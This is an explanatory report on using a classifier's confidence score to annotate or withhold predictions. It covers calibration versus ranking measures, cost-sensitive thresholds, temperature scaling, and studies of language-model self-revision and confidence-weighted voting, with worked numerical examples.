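# Using a model's confidence score to flag, withhold and diagnose its predictions without changing them

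## What a confidence score is and what a system can do with it

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a customer's complaint to the department that should answer it. Most classifiers give each prediction a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The score does not improve the predictions themselves, but a company can use it to act automatically on high-scoring predictions and have its staff check the rest. How many mistakes this removes depends on properties of the score that the model's accuracy does not measure.

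### From input to score

A neural network produces its prediction and its score in one computation. The last layer outputs a raw number for each class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that class j, with logit zⱼ, receives

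pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose a complaint about a double charge produces logits of 4.0 for billing, 1.0 for delivery and 0.5 for product faults. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, so the probabilities are 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. The prediction is billing, the class with the largest probability, and the usual confidence score is that probability, 0.926. Researchers call this score the maximum softmax probability or the softmax response.

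The largest softmax output is used as the score because it would equal the chance that the prediction is right if the softmax outputs were the true probabilities of the classes given the input. In practice they can be far from the true probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this partly to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small change in a logit changes the output a lot. (Lowering the billing logit above from 4 to 3 reduces the score from 0.926 to 0.821.) When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the top probability still averaged 91%.

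The same paper nevertheless made the maximum softmax probability the standard starting point, because right predictions tended to have higher values than wrong ones in every area tested, including images, text and speech. It also requires no second model and no extra computation. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, still use it as their baseline, citing a large comparison in which more elaborate scores often failed to beat it. Scoring a language model's answer is more complicated because the answer spans many tokens and the model can also state its confidence in words, but the same questions apply to the resulting number.

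### Annotate, withhold or replace

A system can use the score in three ways. It can annotate the prediction, showing the score or a warning flag beside it and leaving the decision to the reader. It can withhold the prediction when the score falls below a threshold, and then either leave the case undecided or pass it to a human reviewer (deferral) or a stronger model (escalation). Or it can replace the prediction when the score is low, outputting another label such as the class with the second-highest probability.

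This report covers annotating and withholding predictions, both of which leave the prediction as the model made it. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) organizes its survey of the field by what a system does when a prediction is uncertain: abstain, hand over to another model or a human expert, or inform the user. None of these actions replaces a model's label with another label from the same model.

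Withholding can be defined formally using a selective classifier, which Rabanser and Papernot describe as a classifier h paired with a function g that assigns the score. For an input x and a threshold τ, the system outputs h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. This rule doesn't alter h(x), so every accepted prediction is the one the model would have given anyway. Withholding only changes which answers take effect without a check, and whoever receives a withheld case must correct any error.

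The idea goes back to 1957, when C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation designed a character-recognition system with one channel for each character and one for rejection. Chow looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate, and in 1970 published the general relation between the two rates and an optimum rule for rejecting. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers.

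### A worked case: 10,000 complaints

An invented case will make the measures concrete. A model sorts 10,000 customer complaints by department, and the company sets the threshold at 0.9.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (score 0.9 or higher) | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Withheld (score below 0.9) | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| All complaints | 9,570 | 430 | 10,000 |

The model gets 9,570 of 10,000 predictions right, an accuracy of 95.7%. Coverage, the share of cases whose predictions the system accepts, is 90%. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 180 out of 9,000, or 2%, compared with 4.3% for the model without a threshold. The threshold holds back 250 of the 430 errors, or 58%. The other 180 are confident errors, which pass the threshold, so the company sends those complaints to the wrong department.

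Selective risk should be reported with coverage, because a system can usually lower its risk by accepting less. A risk of 2% is therefore usually harder to achieve at 90% coverage than at 30%. If the company had withheld 1,000 complaints at random, it would have caught about 43 errors, and the selective risk would have stayed at 4.3%. The bound that Rabanser and Papernot use is a score that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. With that score, all 9,000 accepted predictions would have been right, since 9,570 right ones were available. The complaint sorter's selective risk is thus 2 percentage points above the lowest that any score could achieve at this coverage with the same model and predictions.

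Three out of four withheld predictions were right, so the company also pays for a second look at 750 complaints that did not need one.

One more figure matters for later. Among the accepted complaints the mean confidence is 0.98, and 98% of the predictions are right.

### Calibration and ranking quality

That match suggests good calibration but doesn't establish it. Calibration requires the share of right predictions to agree with the score at every value, so about 90% of predictions scored 0.9 should be right, and about 99% of those scored 0.99. The two can agree on average over a range but differ at individual scores within it. Calibration is also separate from ranking quality, which is how well the score places right predictions above wrong ones.

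If a model makes 100 predictions and 70 are right, a confidence score of 0.7 for every prediction is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note of this same case in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. But that score is useless for withholding predictions, because any threshold accepts either all 100 or none. Suppose a second score is 0.99 for each right prediction and 0.95 for each wrong one. It is very badly calibrated, since none of the predictions scored 0.95 are right, but a threshold of 0.97 withholds all 30 errors and keeps all 70 right predictions.

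The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random right prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as how often you would win a bet that the right one has the higher confidence. Ties count half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so the flat score of 0.7 gets an AUROC of 0.5, no better than a coin flip, and the second score gets 1. A value below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to outrank right ones, so a threshold does harm. For the complaint sorter, the table only shows that the AUROC is between about 0.54 and 0.97, because it doesn't show how the score orders cases within the accepted group or within the withheld one.

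For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right predictions and the mean score, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

The flat score has an ECE of 0. The second score has an ECE of 0.29 if the bins are narrow enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99, and 0.28 if one bin runs from 0.9 to 1. The difference is small here, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this dependence on the choice of bins among the measure's main weaknesses. They also describe the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and depends on both calibration and ranking. Lower is better, and the flat score has a Brier score of 0.21 while the second has 0.27. In this example,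 a company that chose its score by ECE or Brier score would therefore pick the flat one, which cannot flag any errors.

The ECE can also be low when a model makes a few errors at very high confidence. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a ratio that weights each wrong prediction by 1/(1 − confidence) and divides the sum of these weights by the total number of predictions. Under good calibration, the ratio should be close to 1. A single error at 0.9999 among 1,000 predictions brings it to at least 10, meaning that a calibrated model would need about ten times as many cases to produce such an error by chance. The same error changes the ECE by at most 0.001. Because the ratio is so sensitive, one unlucky case can change it greatly, especially in a small test set. In the complaint example, the ECE would show no problem for a different reason. With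 ten equal bins, the number used in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), all 9,000 accepted complaints fall into the top bin, where 98% are right and the mean confidence is 0.98, so the gap is zero.

In real models too, better calibration does not always mean better ranking. Tao and colleagues tested 80 language models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found that ECE and AUROC were only weakly correlated, in some comparisons hardly at all. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method that reduced the ECE most made the AUROC worse in most cases. That method, histogram binning, reduces the scores to perhaps ten distinct values, so predictions that share a value can no longer be ranked against each other. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that models could rank their predictions well and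 still give high scores to wrong ones. On handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs, the AUROC was 97%, 93% and 87%, while the mean confidence of the wrong predictions was 86%, 80% and 66%. They read these confidence figures as a warning against taking the softmax output at face value. The warning is fair, but the figures alone do not prove poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets wrong one in ten of the predictions it scores at 0.9.

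Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking quality matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the scores match the actual chance of being correct. Rabanser and Papernot stress that recalibration that stretches or compresses the scores without reordering them doesn't change which cases are accepted at a given coverage, or the errors among them. Much of this disagreement disappears once the use is specified. A reader who sees "0.95" beside a label needs the score to be calibrated, or it will be misleading. A system that withholds the lowest-scoring tenth of its predictions needs only good ranking. A system that withholds everything below 0.9, on the understanding that 0.9 means a 90% chance of being correct, needs both.

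A buyer of a language model will rarely find either property documented. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. Anyone who plans to rely on the score has to test it on a set of cases with known answers, recording the score and whether the prediction was right for each case.

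### Ambiguous and novel inputs

A prediction can be doubtful for two reasons, and a threshold on the softmax score handles one better than the other. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous input lies in a region where the model cannot recover the right relation between inputs and classes, often because the classes overlap there. For example, a customer who paid twice for a parcel that never arrived has a complaint for both billing and delivery, and the text may not show which department should handle it. The model may also be too simple for the true pattern, like a straight line drawn between classes with a curved boundary. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem.

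A novel input is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes, including gaps in the training set, broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the model, and gradual change in the world. The complaint sorter, for example, might receive a complaint about a service that the company launched last month. New training data does help in this case, once someone notices that it is needed.

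The maximum softmax probability is suited to detecting ambiguity, because two classes with similar logits must share the probability between them. It does not measure how far an input lies from the training data. The softmax has to divide a total of 1 among the known classes, and it may give nearly all of it to one class, as it did with the random noise. Novel inputs tend to get lower scores, but how reliably they do so varies a great deal. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts. On those 15 subjects, the score separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 89%. When they added posts on the other five subjects, the score separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 75%. For a model that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and then given weblogs, the figure was only 61%, and the mean confidence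 on the weblogs was 93%. Designers who expect novel inputs therefore often put a separate filter in front of the classifier to compare each input with the training data, without using the prediction.

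## Why the score should not replace the prediction

Replacing a label because its score is low usually makes the system worse, whether the low score comes from an ambiguous input or a novel one. Suppose a model with calibrated probabilities gives a complaint 0.45 for billing, 0.35 for delivery and 0.20 for product faults. The system will be wrong in 55% of such cases if it keeps "billing" and in 65% if it switches to "delivery". Although "billing" is more likely to be wrong than right, the system has to name one department, and billing is still the most likely one.

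The same holds at any score: as long as the probabilities are right, the runner-up is never more likely to be correct than the top label. A score of 0.45 means that an error is likely, but it adds no evidence for delivery beyond what the model used to rank delivery second. Low confidence is a reason to seek new evidence that could change the ranking, for example by checking whether the parcel arrived or asking the customer.

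If the company using the complaint sorter had replaced all 1,000 withheld predictions with the runner-up, it would have lost 750 right answers and gained at most 250, which would require the runner-up to be right every time the top label was wrong. Accuracy would have fallen from 95.7% to 90.7% or lower. Switching improves accuracy only in a group of cases where the runner-up is right more often than the top label, and finding such a group requires labelled cases.

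### When labelled data justify a flip

Suppose a spam filter's predictions with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 are right in only 30% of labelled cases. With two classes, the other label must be right in 70%, so reversing the predictions in that band would help. A calibrated score could not produce this result, because the likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5. The reason to reverse the predictions is therefore the fault in the model shown by the labelled data, not the low score. With three or more classes, the designer would also need to know how often the runner-up was right, because the right answers could be spread over several other labels.

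Flach and Wu, in *Repairing concavities in ROC curves*, turned this kind of correction into a general method. An ROC curve shows how many positives a classifier catches at each rate of false alarms, and the area under it is the AUROC. A dent in the curve marks a range of scores that orders cases badly, and the method inverts the model's output there. Flach and Wu describe the result as a hybrid model. It gives different answers from the original, so the original's test results no longer apply to it.

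If only 30% of the predictions in a band of confidence scores are right, a rule that flips them needs a test on new labelled cases, because chance can easily produce a bad-looking band. If the 30% comes from 6 right predictions out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 52%, so flipping might do nothing or do slight harm. With 60 right out of 200, the interval is 24% to 37%, and the case for flipping is strong. Checking more bands makes a false discovery more likely. If a designer checks ten bands of 20 cases each, and the true rate in every band is 50%, there is a 45% chance that at least one band will show 6 or fewer right.

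A flip that passes its test can also stop working when someone changes how the model runs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared language models with their reasoning mode on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answers whose tokens had a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on, although the model's weights were identical. The direction of this relationship stayed the same in the 32-billion-parameter version. A correction tuned on the smaller model in one mode would therefore have made its predictions worse in the other.

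### Acting against the likelier label

Unequal costs are a better reason to go against the model's top label, because doing so can then be right even when the probabilities are perfect. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that a system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a filter gives a message a 0.4 probability of being harmful and a 0.6 probability of being benign. Delivering a harmful message costs 10 units, and blocking a benign one costs 1. The expected cost is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for delivering the message and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for blocking it, so the system should block it even though it is probably benign.

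In general, if p is the probability of harm, blocking is cheaper when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Solving for p gives a threshold:

p* = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Here the threshold is 1/11, so the filter should block anything with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that it depends heavily on accurate probabilities. Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment when a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are too extreme.

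The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Suppose the chance of fraud is 5%. For a payment of $1,000, refusing loses $18 on average and approving loses $31, so the bank should refuse. For a payment of $100, refusing still loses $18 but approving loses about $3, so the bank should approve. The bank should act differently on the two payments even though the prediction for both is "legitimate" with a score of 0.95.

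A system should therefore record the prediction, the score and the action separately. For the message filter, the log might look like this:

| Message | Prediction | Score | Action | Reason for the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benign | 0.97 | Deliver | Chance of harm (0.03) is below 0.09 |
| B | Benign | 0.60 | Block | Chance of harm (0.40) is above 0.09 |
| C | Harmful | 0.55 | Deliver | A reviewer read it and found it benign |

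If the log had only one field and listed message B as "harmful", six out of ten such entries would be false. Anyone who used the log to measure the model's accuracy or retrain it would inherit those errors. Separate fields also make the policy easy to change. If the company later decides that both kinds of error are equally bad, it can raise the threshold to 0.5 and let messages like B through without changing the model or its predictions.

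### When "uncertain" becomes "safe"

Sometimes a system replaces predictions without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose the filter marks messages "harmful", "safe" or, whenever the score is below 0.7, "uncertain", and the next program blocks messages marked "harmful" and delivers everything else. Suppose also that the "uncertain" messages include 1,000 that the model predicts to be harmful, with an average score of 0.6. The system delivers all 1,000, and if the scores are calibrated, about 600 of them are harmful. Without the "uncertain" category, the system would have blocked them all. The category was meant to make the filter more careful, but it has the same effect as changing 1,000 predictions from "harmful" to "safe". With the values given above, delivering these messages has an expected loss of 6,000 units, compared with 400 for blocking them.

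Engineers say a system fails open if it lets every uncertain message through, and fails closed if it blocks them all. Both defaults override some of the model's predictions. Failing closed overrides every uncertain prediction of "benign", though with a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, it would usually do less harm than failing open. Holding each uncertain message until someone has checked it avoids both defaults, but it delays messages and takes reviewers' time. If the system releases held messages that nobody has read within 24 hours, it still fails open on a busy day.

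The designer should choose the default by expected loss, as with any other action, and log each use of it as a default, for example "uncertain, delivered after 24 hours". The company can then count how many harmful messages were delivered by default. It should also test the whole chain of programs, because a test of the filter alone would count these messages as withheld.

### When a high score overrides other evidence

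The reverse mistake is to dismiss contrary evidence from a person or a rule because the score is high. The score depends only on the model and its input, so it doesn't reflect anything learned elsewhere. Suppose the filter predicts that a message is benign with a calibrated score of 0.95, but the message contains a link on a list of known phishing sites. Among messages with this score, suppose such links appear in 60% of the harmful ones and 1% of the benign ones. Of 10,000 messages with this score, 500 are harmful and 9,500 are benign, and a listed link appears in 300 of the harmful ones and 95 of the benign ones. A message with a listed link is therefore harmful in 300 out of 395 cases, or 76%. The calculation already includes the model's 0.95, so citing that score as a reason to ignore the link counts it twice.

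The complaint sorter could have the same problem. Suppose the delivery department receives a complaint about a bill and sends it back, but the routing software does not allow anyone to reassign a complaint with a score above 0.9. The software would then prevent staff from correcting almost all of the 180 confident errors. Even without that rule, people can leave an error uncorrected if a high score makes them doubt their own reading of the complaint.

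Changing the label is right in these cases because the new evidence favors a specific alternative. A low score on its own is not evidence for any particular alternative.

### Language models that revise their answers

A language model can reconsider its answer instead of mechanically switching to the runner-up. Replacement would be justified if this corrected more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 could correct some of its errors, but it couldn't identify wrong answers reliably enough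 to improve overall. When the experimenters used the correct answers to stop it from revising answers that were already right, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%.

Results with newer models are more varied. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and on Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The counts behind some of these results show how differently revision can turn out:

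| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 301 | 50 | +11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27 | 31 | −0.3 |

The largest gain probably overstates the value of revision. GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% on the same problems in 2023, so a starting accuracy of 17.4% suggests that the first prompt or the length limit lowered the model's score. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem in earlier work on self-correction, where some of the gains disappeared once the first prompt contained the same instructions as the second.

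Starting accuracy also matters. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for each wrong one, so revision helps only if the model overturns right answers at less than a ninth of the rate at which it repairs wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ and overturned only 5.4% of its right ones, but still lost accuracy. The wording of the request also affects the result. Zhang compared five wordings on BoolQ across 11 models. All five lowered accuracy on average, and those that pushed harder for a change lowered it more than a neutral request did.

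A more selective policy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to decide when to revise, using features of the first answer that included the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, selective revision reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for keeping every answer and 72.3% for revising them all. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, however, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm that the training and test questions were separate for every model.

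Confidence alone has worked less well as a guide to when to revise an answer. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), which studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents, a rule based on the model's stated confidence revised 85% to 93% of first drafts and gained less than 0.1 percentage points over revising all of them. Two other studies tested models that other speakers pressed to change their answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that initial confidence predicted harmful changes with a median AUROC of only about 0.62. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a confidence rule could stop about 95% of harmful changes only by blocking most of the helpful ones. Confidence in the first answer can at best indicate whether that answer is wrong. The value of a revision also depends on whether the second answer will be right, and a question that is hard for the model on the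 first try is often still hard on the second.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for revision. In tests of five models on seven tasks, revision improved the pooled results on every task. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, which require finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17.9% of all its answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, raising its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. This difference fits the argument against replacement. A proposed solution to a satisfiability problem is easy to check against the formula, so the second pass produces real evidence about whether the first answer was right. Many multiple-choice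 questions have no comparable check, so a second pass may only produce another opinion from the same model.

The low starting accuracy on some tasks also helps to explain the gains. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 11% right. Revision made more than three quarters of those right answers wrong, but accuracy still rose to 13.5% because there were so many wrong answers to correct. A company whose model is already right 95% of the time should not expect the same gain. It can measure the effect by running the revision step on labelled cases and counting how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong.

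### Voting among several answers

The strongest case for letting confidence influence the answer comes from methods that sample many answers to the same question. The basic version, called self-consistency or majority voting, takes the most common answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, added confidence to the vote. They computed a score for each sample from the model's token probabilities, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. Each candidate answer a then receives the total

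V(a) = Σ Cₜ, summed over the samples t that ended in answer a,

where Cₜ is the score of sample t, and the answer with the largest total wins. Suppose three samples end in 18 with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and two end in 24 with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain vote gives 18, but the weighted totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the weighted vote gives 24. Before the vote, the method can also discard all but the most confident samples.

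Keeping only the 10% of samples with the most confident endings, out of 512 per question, raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition. This gain is large, but it amounts to about four of the test's 30 problems. The same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on that competition from 92.9% to 88.9%, and Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers.

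Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding samples, since weighting alone changed little. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 samples and weighted them by average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of a plain vote's for every model and test they list. Althoubi found the same with eight samples per question. None of 280 combinations of method, model and test beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin, and the weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. That study did not test discarding samples. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than plain voting on competition mathematics, using a different weighting that favors samples in which confidence rises from the beginning to the end. This weighting can also reduce the influence of the number of samples behind each answer.

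These methods change which answer the user receives, but they differ from altering a single prediction because other samples support the new answer. In the example above, 24 wins because two samples reached it with high confidence, and low confidence in 18 would not have been enough without them. Discarding a sample is like withholding a prediction, because its vote doesn't pass to another answer. Confidence also works better as part of a vote than for picking a single winner. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which drew 16 samples for each trivia question, plain voting reached 78.6%, weighted voting 79.1%, and taking the single most confident sample 77.8%. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains that picking one response gives up the main strength of voting, which is that scattered errors rarely outnumber the right answer.

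The winner of the vote becomes the system's prediction, and its share of the total weight can serve as a new confidence score. Fu and colleagues use this share to decide when to stop sampling in the version of their method that generates samples one after another. The system keeps drawing samples until the leading answer has at least 95% of the weight or the budget runs out.

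## Choosing a score and calibrating it

Many numbers can serve as a confidence score, including the share of a vote. Some scores are produced with each prediction, while others need extra runs of the model or access to its internals. Scores also differ in how well they rank predictions and how well calibrated they are. Some calibration methods can change the prediction itself.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

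Suppose a complaint produces logits of 4 for billing, 2 for delivery and 1 for product faults. After rounding, the softmax probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A program can compute several scores from these numbers, and one more if it has other models to consult:

| Score | How to compute it | Value for this complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Largest p | 0.84 |
| Softmax margin | Largest p minus second-largest p | 0.73 |
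| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ (lower means more confident) | 0.52 |
| Largest logit | Largest z | 4 |
| Logit margin | Largest z minus second-largest z | 2 |
| Ensemble agreement | Share of M models that give the same label | 0.8 if four of five say "billing" |

With two classes, the maximum softmax probability, both margins and the entropy all rank cases in the same order, so it doesn't matter which of them a system uses to withhold predictions. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.5 for the top class and 0.1 for each of five others. The first input is more doubtful by the margin (0 against 0.4), but the second is more doubtful by the entropy (1.50 against 0.69). If the probabilities are right, both predictions have a 50% chance of being wrong, and only the maximum softmax probability gives them the same score. The other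 scores are still worth trying because a model's probabilities are often wrong.

The largest logit reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The overall level helps to detect errors in some models but not in others.

Entropy is also common when a model answers several yes-or-no questions about one input. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) computed it separately for each of four conditions and compared it with a method that rejects a prediction if its confidence interval includes 0.5. Entropy gave the higher average ranking quality for the diagnoses. However, their rule rejects an image only if all four predictions are uncertain, so an image with a doubtful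 effusion isn't rejected outright if the model confidently predicts no edema. A hospital that acts on each finding would need a threshold for each one.

All these scores except ensemble agreement take almost no extra computation. Designers usually build an ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting points, so five members take about five times as much computation to train and run. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) left ensembles out of their tests partly for this reason, and partly because some studies suggest that ensembles help mainly by making better predictions. Averaging the members' probabilities may also change the original model's label, so a designer who wants to keep the original predictions can use the other members only to score them.

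### Temperature scaling by hand

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, so the probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The top label is still billing, but its score has fallen from 0.84 to 0.63. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the prediction stays the same at any temperature.

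A company can apply temperature scaling even if its supplier reveals only the probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, the company takes the square root of each probability and divides by the sum of the square roots.

The designer finds T with labelled cases that played no part in training. A large network may get nearly all its training cases right, which would make very high confidence look justified. The usual criterion is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p over the held-out cases, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class. Suppose 100 held-out complaints all have logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the right department is billing for 70 of them, delivery for 20 and product faults for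 10. The loss at each temperature is:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.870 |
| 1.56 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.814 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.56, where the probabilities match the observed shares. Real complaints have many different logits, so one temperature can't match every group this well, but it can correct general overconfidence. The best temperature is easy to find because, as Mattei and Loureiro prove, the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the held-out set contains at least one wrong prediction.

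If the set contains no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the "calibrated" model would give every prediction a score of 1. This can easily happen with an accurate model and a small set. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 cases. To prevent this, Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing a temperature below 1.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the method popular, calling it the simplest and fastest of the techniques it compared and often the most effective. But it does not always help. In *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020), Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues tested it on 14 combinations of network and image collection. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of them, for example from 6.5% to 2.1% for one network on ImageNet, a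 collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the 14th, a different network on ImageNet, the ECE rose from 6.1% to 7.1%. That network had been underconfident before calibration, and a single temperature can leave some ranges of scores too high and others too low.

### How temperature can reorder cases

Temperature scaling never reorders the classes of one input, but it can reorder inputs, and therefore change which predictions a system withholds. Compare the complaint above with another whose logits are 4, 2.4 and −4:

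| Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| 4, 2.4, −4 | 0.832 | 0.681 |

At T = 1, the complaint with logits 4, 2 and 1 has the higher score, but at T = 2 it has the lower one. A higher temperature moves probability towards the less likely classes. This complaint's score falls further because it has two plausible alternatives, while the other has only one. If the company has the staff to check only one of the two complaints, the temperature determines which one they check.

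With two classes this can't happen, because the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. The largest logit and the logit margin also keep their order with any number of classes, because temperature scaling divides every value by the same T. For the maximum softmax probability, Cattelan and Silva cite an earlier study in which the usual calibration temperature made some ImageNet classifiers better at selective classification and others worse. They therefore also chose T specifically for selective classification, by minimizing the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels.

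A designer who wants to calibrate scores without changing their order can recalibrate the score itself rather than the logits. Platt scaling, for example, maps a score s to 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b))), with a and b fitted to held-out cases. It preserves the order of the scores if a is positive.

### Calibrators that can change the label

More flexible methods can correct errors that a single temperature misses, but many of them can also change the prediction. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and added constant. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for measuring uncertainty, explains that this can correct a model that is too confident about some classes and not others. But if a complaint has logits of 2.0 for billing and 1.8 for delivery, and the method adds 0.5 to every delivery logit, delivery rises to 2.3 and the label changes from billing to delivery.

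Matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones. With 1,000 classes, it fits 1,001,000 numbers, compared with 2,000 for vector scaling and one for temperature scaling. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that it can overfit because calibration sets are usually small. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes a label, so a more flexible method with the same guarantee must be nonlinear.

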